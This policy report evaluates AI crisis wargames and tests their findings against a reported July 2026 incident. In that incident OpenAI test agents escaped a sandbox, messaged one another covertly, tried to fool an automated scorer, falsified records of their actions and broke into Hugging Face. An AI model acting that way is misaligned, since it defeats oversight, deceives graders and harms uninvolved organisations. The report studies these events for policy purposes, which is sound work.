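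RAND's analysts also decided which findings to report. They watched the sessions, then searched the notes for the judgements that seemed most critical, including needs that players had only implied. This can reveal things that players took for granted, but someone else might interpret the same remark differently. RAND could test this by asking two people who hadn't attended to each list the most critical judgements in the notes, then comparing the lists.

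The funding raises a similar question. RAND paid for Robot Insurgency from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. The designers say they chose to emphasise loss of control.

The exercises had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the role-playing added. A dozen experts with a briefing paper might also have asked for attribution, shutdown switches and backups, at less cost. The exercises may be better at exposing conflicts between departments' plans, such as mobilising against China while asking for its help.

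A scenario also steers players towards the gaps built into it. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in turn 1, so players were almost certain to ask for better attribution. Their failure to find one response that suited every suspect is more informative, because the designers hadn't created that problem simply by leaving something out of the briefing. The European players were more concerned with crisis thresholds and a compromised national champion, but this doesn't show that Europeans and Americans think differently, because in the FlowGPT scenario players knew that criminals were responsible and the government had a stake in the developer.

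The findings depend just as much on what a scenario leaves out. Robot Insurgency begins after the agents have attacked systems around the world. A scenario that started with a single copy of a model on rented computers would probably have led players to ask about detection, reporting duties and contacts at cloud providers. These measures could stop a crisis while it is still small, but they hardly appear in the findings.

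Exercises can also increase the concern they record. The 1995 team admitted to packing the most serious cyber threats it had found into a short period. Molander and colleagues observed that, in the great majority of groups, players took the threat more seriously as the exercise went on. The players may have been learning something true, since many had little experience of the subject. But a frightening enough story could have had the same effect even if it was unlikely.

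Finally, players don't have to pay for what they request, so Robot Insurgency produced a list of new capabilities without costs, and players had no reason to say which they would give up. They may also have asked for things that already exist, because a junior analyst is unlikely to know about a classified plan. A government would have to check with the relevant agencies before treating an item as a policy gap. If an official doesn't know about an existing tool, that is still a problem, but a briefing could fix it.

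RAND makes fairly modest claims. It calls the Robot Insurgency findings an "initial view", says that its list of capabilities isn't exhaustive, and plans to judge which policies are best only after running a scenario enough times. Millot and colleagues were similarly careful in 1993. They claimed no statistical relevance for their findings but believed that they had uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington. The AI exercises also seem able to reveal the range of views and needs, but the number of groups that mention one is weak evidence of how common it is among officials.

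### Rerunning a crisis with the missing tools

RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again and give players some of what earlier groups lacked, perhaps better-protected infrastructure or the ability to trace the attack quickly. It may also give players a finished playbook to criticise. It then intends to compare scenarios to see which capabilities help in several kinds of crisis.

Giving players fast attribution in an exercise would be a much better test of its value than asking them what they want. If they still can't agree on a response, attribution is not the main obstacle. If they agree quickly, the case for funding it is stronger.

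If RAND compared new groups with the old ones, the result would be hard to interpret because both the players and the script would have changed. It could instead recruit all the groups at the same time and choose at random which ones receive the new attribution tool. Suppose it ran eight groups, four with the tool and four without, and each group with the tool agreed on a response while none of the others did. If the tool made no difference, this result would occur by chance only one time in 70. With two groups on each side, the equivalent result would occur by chance one time in six. Eight runs should be feasible for an organisation that held 52 in a year.

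The tool should also be as unreliable as it would be in real life. If the facilitator announces that AI agents are responsible, players learn how much perfect attribution would help. Real investigators might be 70% confident of this on the second day, and some players would still want to prepare for war with China. Giving players that 70% estimate could show whether a government needs better attribution or a plan for acting without it.

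## Intelligence Rising and other role-playing games about AI competition

RAND writes the second half of the crises in its exercises in advance, so the players' decisions never change what happens next. In a competitive game, by contrast, players act as rival governments and AI companies, choose policies and research over several turns, and have to deal with what the other teams did. This can show how a policy fails once an opponent responds to it. It also gives the designers more influence over the findings, because someone has to decide the result of every move.

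Wargamers call the process of deciding the results of players' moves adjudication. In the simplest version, a facilitator announces what happens. Other games use dice or tables that compare the resources each side has committed, and some have a separate team of judges. Detailed rules make decisions consistent across players but take time to learn, a problem that dates back to the Prussian map games. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a recent game at the college that went back to free judgement. Its designers used AI to help write detailed responses to students' moves, so that students could concentrate on their plans rather than the rules.

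Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, combines dice with a facilitator's judgement.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived the game after playing in a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017. A standard game has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Each turn represents two years, and the story often covers 10 to 14 years.

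Players usually form four teams, representing the United States, China and a technology company from each country. Each team has scores for military power, soft power, cyber power and budget, as well as a number of AI researchers. A team wins if one of its scores stays three points above everyone else's for a full turn, or if it safely builds radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or steam power did. Everyone loses if the world's stability score falls to zero or if a team deploys such AI without enough safety work.

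The moves below are invented, but the rules come from *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the players' slides for an earlier online version of the game. The teams first negotiate, privately if they like. Each team then commits to two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its researchers, without knowing what the others have chosen.

| Team | Public action | Second action | Researchers work on |
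|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ban chip exports to China | Publicly campaign against AI propaganda | Safety |
| China | Propose a safety treaty | Secretly hack Alphabet | Safety |
| Alphabet | Advertise its safety record | Secretly recruit Tencent's staff | More capable models |
| Tencent | Open a research centre | Secretly strengthen its cyber defences | New products |

The facilitator then resolves all the actions together by rolling six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. Suppose China rolls one die for each point of cyber power it uses and needs a single success. Three dice give it a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³), and five dice give it an 87% chance. If the hack works, the facilitator tells only China, and Alphabet may not find out until China has caught up.

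The facilitator also decides how the moves affect the rest of the world. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the facilitator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That judgement is defensible, but another facilitator could have left the odds unchanged, and the players would then have faced a different crisis.

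### A study of 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The data are the recollections of three facilitators, who had all helped design the game. They had filled in a form describing events and themes after only 17 of the games. Each facilitator reviewed the forms from their own games and listed recurring storylines. Alexander Saeri, who had run none of the games and later led the Delphi study of AI risks, then helped them group their answers.

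When research was public, the company teams almost always raced each other. They spent much time persuading governments that AI safety was important, but put off safety work themselves. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop such AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party cheated. Teams stole model weights or research secrets so often that some players discovered near the end of the game that they had lost their lead.

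Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to building radically transformative AI. Stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The better endings usually involved cooperation between states, and pausing development to check safety also helped.

Many of these patterns are plausible, but the rules encouraged several of them. The second column of this table is an interpretation, except for the entry on governments, which the designers confirm.

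| Pattern | Feature of the game that encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies race | A team can win alone, and the slides list no shared victory |
| Governments fall behind | The designers made companies' advances cause new problems unless governments acted early |
| Treaty partners cheat | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it wants to |
| American policy is erratic | The United States holds an election every two turns, decided partly by dice |
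| Simultaneous success ends badly | Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately for safety |

Each team rolls separately for whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone. A close race is therefore more dangerous than a clear lead, even if nobody cuts corners. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe falls to 64% when two teams deploy in the same turn and 51% when three do. Separate rolls assume that the systems' flaws are unrelated, but companies often use similar methods, which would tend to make their systems safe or unsafe together.

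The most striking finding is harder to attribute to the rules. No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players worked on AI safety or were training to. It is discouraging that people who knew the danger still went ahead, but they faced the choice at the end of a four-hour game. Unlike a real company, which would still exist the following year, a team that waited might have had no turn left in which to benefit.

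Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The facilitators had designed the game, observed it and written the paper, were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and had regularly compared notes, so their reflections weren't independent. Players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The game also left out start-ups as actors, even though they were producing many of the best AI systems.

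These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The study reports that China usually behaved more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously, but none of the 35 games with a physical location took place in China. It also reports that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and agreements, but the facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from one party's president to the other's. Both results may reflect the players' expectations of those governments more than how the governments would actually behave.

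The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, but the published breakdown has no category for government bodies. The study is therefore weak evidence about what officials would do, but better evidence that a group of informed people, given these incentives, tends to end up in a race it says it does not want.

The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. Their concern may be justified, but the wars in the games broke out under rules the facilitators had written.

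Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the study in the journal *Futures*. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now manages the game, which has five versions for different audiences. In 2023 the team added a "policy tree" based on research into governing frontier AI. Games with the policy tree could be more useful for finding policy gaps, but the study excluded them. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher said he wanted to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration.

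A 2026 documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, but the British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) credits the film's wargame to Marc Warner, an AI entrepreneur. The players included the retired generals Stanley McChrystal and Patrick Sanders. The film-makers are raising money to run wargames for governments, according to Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising*.

### The "AI 2027" exercise

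The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise starts much closer to the crisis. Each turn lasts about half an hour and represents a few months, and AI improves at the pace of the project's "AI 2027" scenario. SHRM, an American human resources association, reports that the project has run the exercise for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers.

One participant plays the AI. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes doing this in a game with about a dozen people, including one playing the US president, one playing a chief of staff and one representing the whole AI safety community. He rolled dice to determine his character's values, and they produced an AI that would choose its own survival over the good of humanity, though it wasn't evil.

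Having a person play the AI improves on RAND's Robot Insurgency, in which rogue agents follow a script. A player can lie, bargain and exploit a quarrel between governments, so the others have to consider the AI's goals. But Adler points out that a person can't invent the plans of a superintelligence. The facilitator must decide whether moves beyond human ability would succeed, such as talking a president out of shutting the AI down. If the facilitator usually lets such persuasion work, players will conclude that governments need protection from persuasive AI.

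The outcomes also depend heavily on how the game is set up. In one variant, an American president who took the danger very seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in another variant, where China took the danger just as seriously but the other players behaved much as people expect them to. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't want a deal. It also had little time, because the story started about nine months before superintelligence. Two games can't settle whether China could lead a pause, but they suggest it would be useful for Chinese diplomats, and for other countries behind in the race, to work out what they could offer Washington and how early they would have to offer it.

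When the project announced *AI 2027*, it said wargames had informed the scenario, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts. It didn't say which events came from the games. The published scenario now in turn sets the pace of AI progress in the exercise. If players find that governments have too little time to respond, this doesn't confirm the scenario, because the short timetable was an assumption. Measured progress in 2025 was slower than that timetable. The project also campaigns on the issue, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

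A simple check would be to run the exercise at two speeds. If a policy fails only at the faster speed, officials lack time and could close the gap by preparing earlier. If it fails at both speeds, the policy itself needs improvement.

### What a longer game can add

In Intelligence Rising, players try out the kind of recommendation that often ends a two-hour discussion, such as "seek an agreement with China". They sign the agreement and then find out whether it lasts. The facilitator tells each party how hard it would be to cheat, based on how much effort the players put into checking compliance. Weak inspection makes cheating easier, so players can see that a government needs inspectors and technical tests as well as negotiators. They rarely made audits of AI companies a priority, which suggests that people overlook gaps in inspection even when they expect others to deceive them.

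The games also raised the question of what the winner of the race would do to everyone else, which officials in an emergency meeting would probably never reach. States attacked the leader partly because they feared living under its system permanently. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement, made well in advance, that protects each state's independence. No government has an obvious way to make others believe such a promise.

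A game played over several turns can also show a policy weakening. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early, then moved on to other goals while the technology kept advancing. Other governments waited until the last turns to nationalise a company or partner with it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that governments prepare the legal options for either step in advance, with safeguards.

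Limiting each team to two actions is another advantage over RAND's format, in which players can ask for any number of new tools. An American team that uses both actions to win an election has none left for AI. The limit is crude, since a real government can do more than two things in two years, but senior officials' time is also limited.

The drawback is a loss of detail. A player can announce that the United States will "regulate AI companies" without naming an agency, a law or a budget. Players might learn that the policy came too late, but not that nobody had the power to carry it out. Planners could use a competitive game to find policies that fail, then ask a RAND-style group who would have needed to do what to prevent one of those failures.

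Narrower games could supply some of the detail, as the facilitators suggest. For example, *AGI animals wargame* describes a September 2025 exercise in which 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement tested their own campaign methods in a world with advanced AI. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts, and mass protest struggled against political crackdowns. The participants learned something specific about their plans, but how much it applies outside the game depends on how readily the designers allowed such shocks.

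### AI models as players

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took four years to play, but they are still a small sample. Suppose a treaty would collapse in half of all possible games. In 43 games, the observed share could fall anywhere from about 35% to 65% by chance. With 400 games, the range would narrow to about 45% to 55%. Nobody will assemble hundreds of groups of officials, so researchers have tried using AI models as players. Hogan and Brennen (2024) built Snow Globe, a system in which language models, alone or with people, can handle any stage of an open-ended wargame, from writing the scenario to analysing the result.

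Hundreds of games played by models can show precisely how the models behave, but not necessarily how people would. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cast GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

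The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's beliefs. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and a few games included a strategic nuclear attack. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Human leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A planner who relied on these models might wrongly conclude that no government would accept a compromise.

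The choice of model and a small change in the scenario also greatly affected the results. Claude won all its games against other models without a deadline, but only 33% with one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75% when there was a deadline. These percentages come from very few games (GPT-5.2's 0% amounts to four defeats), but the reversal is large enough to be a reason for caution. If a ministry ran a scenario 500 times with one model and one deadline, it could get very consistent results that would be different with another model.

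Payne's games had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last weakness is especially serious for a game like Intelligence Rising, where a cautious finance minister and a reckless company founder need to behave differently. All of these models are now out of date. Newer ones may do better, but researchers would have to test them against people again to find out. Payne thinks simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

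Models also can't replace what human players learn about one another. A transcript of models playing can't reveal, for example, that the real energy department has never spoken to the real cyber agency. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why people reach their decisions, which they explain in the discussion afterwards. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, but the reasons a model states may not be what caused its decision.

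Military organisations are trying more limited uses, in which people still play. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, which tested whether people and AI could work together in such a game. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system playing the opposing state in an Arctic crisis. An AI opponent could be useful for practice even if it doesn't accurately imitate the Russian government, as long as the organisers don't treat its moves as predictions.

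Models may be most useful for testing the game itself. Designers could have them play Intelligence Rising 200 times under the current rules and 200 times with a shared victory for teams that keep a treaty. If the treaty collapsed in 80% of the first set and 30% of the second, the designers would have reason to suspect that their scoring was producing the race. They could then ask human groups to play both versions, since people may respond to the change differently. Designers could then spend their limited time with officials on the rules that seem to decide the outcome.

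## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents as a test of the exercises' findings

Players in an exercise or game can only guess which policy gaps would matter in a real crisis. Some of those guesses can now be checked against a real break-in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. The Medicare break-in in Australia happened earlier but became public later.

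### From a hacking test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. It ran them with some safeguards switched off, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that should have kept them off the internet. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

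| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on an internal system. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team notices this and some unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test whose agents are using a message board. They let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the compromised system offline, makes fixes and resumes testing |
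| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert, finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model |

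Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also took internal credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

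Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Faults in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, so those agents looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help their "peers".

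It is unclear when the US government found out. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had done the same. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July.

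### Six gaps checked against the event

The exercises here are RAND's Robot Insurgency, with American players, and FlowGPT, with European officials. The verdicts are this report's own.

| Gap | Exercise that named it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Robot Insurgency | Appeared |
| Reliance on the developer's account | FlowGPT | Appeared |
| Independent technical skill | Both | Appeared in part |
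| Thresholds for declaring a crisis | FlowGPT | Appeared inside OpenAI, but cannot be judged for governments |
| Power to intervene | Robot Insurgency | Cannot be judged |
| Contact between governments | Both | Did not matter |

**Attribution.** All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a fast way to tell who was behind an attack. In July, identifying the attacker took nine days from the first intrusion. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked it out themselves, when they found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials and that traces of OpenAI's systems had turned up at Hugging Face. The delay did Hugging Face little harm because it had already shut the agents out. It probably harmed OpenAI more, since agents gained control of part of its research infrastructure on 19 July. The main concern in the exercise, that Washington would blame China by mistake, didn't arise.

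**Reliance on the developer's account.** This is the closest match between the exercises and the real event. Shamir and colleagues had published the FlowGPT findings on 1 July, ten days before the attack. In the real event, OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. The incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and the extent of the damage were all out of scope. METR says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the team back to fill in what was missing.

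**Independent technical skill.** OpenAI first reported, in July, that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Outside investigators found that fooling the scorer was the more important motive. Hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that are trying to deceive whatever grades them. But the investigators came from two non-profits, not a government, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. CNAS (2026) responded to the incident by calling for more capacity at the US government's AI testing centre. The July incident didn't show whether a government team could have done the same work.

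**Thresholds.** Officials in the FlowGPT exercises lost time debating whether they faced a crisis. No government had to decide that in July, because the attack had been over for eight days when the public learned who was responsible. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar decision on 27 June, when they could see that agents were using an improvised message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the board's significance even after the outage in early July. If a rule had been agreed in advance, for example that any test stops if its agents communicate without permission, the staff wouldn't have had to make that judgement.

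**Power to intervene.** Both companies acted without an order, so the event can't show whether governments need a power to shut models down. Within days, two members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill" switch bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI's shutdown suggests that such a law could be hard to carry out. The company reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Under a government order, even a developer that wants to comply may overlook a version of its model.

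**Contact between governments.** Both companies are American, and no other government had to act to end the attack, so a back channel to Beijing would have served no purpose.

### What no exercise had anticipated

Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker. According to the blog Notes by Lex, the company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped with the defence.

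In the FlowGPT exercise, the open-weight model was only a threat. American players in Robot Insurgency mostly saw China as a suspect, a rival or a reluctant partner. Players in both exercises seem not to have asked what would happen if the victim's own AI tools refused to help. This looks like a policy gap that governments and developers could close fairly easily by agreeing on how an organisation under attack can prove its identity and get access to a less restricted model.

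The July agents also behaved differently from the silent, unexplained agents in Smith and colleagues' exercise. They wrote to one another constantly, and OpenAI had records of their reasoning. Officials who wanted to know what the agents were trying to do would have needed access to OpenAI's logs.

The cause was unexpected too. Players in both exercises wanted governments to have better ways of testing or analysing AI systems, but the July break-in happened because a test went wrong. RAND has published results from only a few of its scenarios, so players may have raised these points in an unpublished run.

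### What the law required

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell a government or the public about the break-in. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that no current policy on frontier AI would have required this.

California's SB 53 comes closest. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and Counsel Stack's text of the law has a separate provision for an imminent risk of death. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds of incident:

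- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

Nobody was hurt in July and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break it into three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They thought the first two were arguable and the third was the hardest to meet.

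They were writing in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR later found clear signs that agents had falsified the record of their own actions, mostly in small trials. That strengthens the case for deception, although the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. California had taken a position more than two weeks before METR published. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from its emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

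Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which seems closer to the wording. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.

Their main objection is that the law requires a developer to establish whether a model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it knows whether it must report. But governments want reports so they can answer such questions. Even a report that the law did require would contain little more than a date and a short summary.

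The dates show why the definition matters more than the deadline. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a 15-day limit would have run until 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. But if the law had covered near-misses, the reporting period could have started on 27 June. With a 72-hour deadline, a report would then have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone in government would have understood the report.

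Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside this duty. The duty applies to models that a company has placed on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point.

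This argument has two difficulties, and a court could reasonably accept or reject it. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended a closed test, but Hugging Face's servers were real, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Second, the argument fits the research model better than GPT-5.6, which had a commercial version by the time OpenAI published its report.

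### Lawsuits, inquiries and new laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

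The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the alerts in May and June make that claim hard to dismiss. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, even a state with legal powers to demand documents still relied on what the developer chose to share, which bears on the gap that the European exercises identified. The court hasn't ruled on the complaint's allegations.

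The European Commission began with documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily. (Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models got into three outside organisations during testing.) *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open investigations in December or January and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission may get around the research exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

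A separate case shows the limits of any reporting duty. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. OpenAI eventually filed an EU incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers, not the company or the AI Office, had found the activity. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable damage.

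Two American state laws that take effect in 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, Arnold and Llerena point out. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. If the July break-in happened again that month, a developer could make the same argument for not reporting it, despite the 72-hour deadline. The Illinois law does address reliance on the developer's account by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

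Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected events, signs of dangerous capabilities and security failures, even if no one has been harmed and even if the model has not been released. To reduce the reporting burden, a developer could send a short notice first and the details once the emergency is over. OpenAI seems open to something like this. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and legislators from New York and Illinois have called on AI companies to form a safety pact.

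### How much one incident can show

The July break-in is a single event. It did limited harm, so it couldn't test backups, emergency messages to the public, or other measures for a crisis that kills people or disables infrastructure. If the agents had attacked a power company and kept going, the conclusions about shutdown powers and contact between governments might well have been different.

Exercises also name so many gaps that some are likely to match any incident. If each of the six gaps had an independent 50% chance of appearing in a serious AI incident, at least two would appear 89% of the time, even if the players had no special insight. The six are also a favourable selection. Of the eight requests from Robot Insurgency listed earlier in this report, only fast attribution clearly mattered in July.

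Hindsight makes the findings and the break-in look like a closer match than they were. RAND published its findings before the attack, so nobody could adjust them to fit, but the judgements about which ones matched came afterwards and rest on a loose standard. For example, "reliance on the developer's account" would describe almost any incident inside an AI company. For a fairer test, the organisers of an exercise could state in advance what would show that each gap had appeared, and someone who took no part could score the next incident.

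RAND could also turn the July event into an exercise that starts two weeks before the attack. Players would know only what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, which was that there had been a security alert and that some agents were leaving one another messages. They would have to decide whether to stop the test and whom to tell.

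## What governments did with exercise findings on pandemics and AI security

Most AI exercises are too recent to show whether anyone will act on their findings, but British pandemic planning has a long public record because an official inquiry examined it after Covid-19. The AI exercises that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran in 2024 have a shorter public record.

### Exercises Cygnus and Alice

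In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved nations, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) calls it a command post exercise, which is larger than a tabletop and lets officials practise running the response from their own organisations. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's national crisis centre.

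*Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), describes the results of Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons and an overall finding that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead couldn't expand quickly enough. Organisations had planned separately, and officials relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. The health service intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of support to take them.

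Eight months before Cygnus, health officials held a smaller exercise called Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS in England. The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed protective equipment, quarantine in hotels and the legal right to restrict people's movements. They also looked at South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak in 2015. Alice ended with 12 actions, including planning to expand testing, writing a briefing on South Korea's experience, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

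In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus were still incomplete at UK level, so at most eight were complete when Covid-19 reached Britain months earlier. Scotland had done better, with eight incomplete. The health department was responsible for assigning the 12 actions from Exercise Alice but never did. Its top official told the inquiry that staff had partly pursued some of them, but nobody had finished the South Korean briefing or the quarantine plan.

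### Why the work stalled

Ministers responded to Cygnus at first. In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council agreed that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. However, nobody at the meeting mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion, that Britain could not cope.

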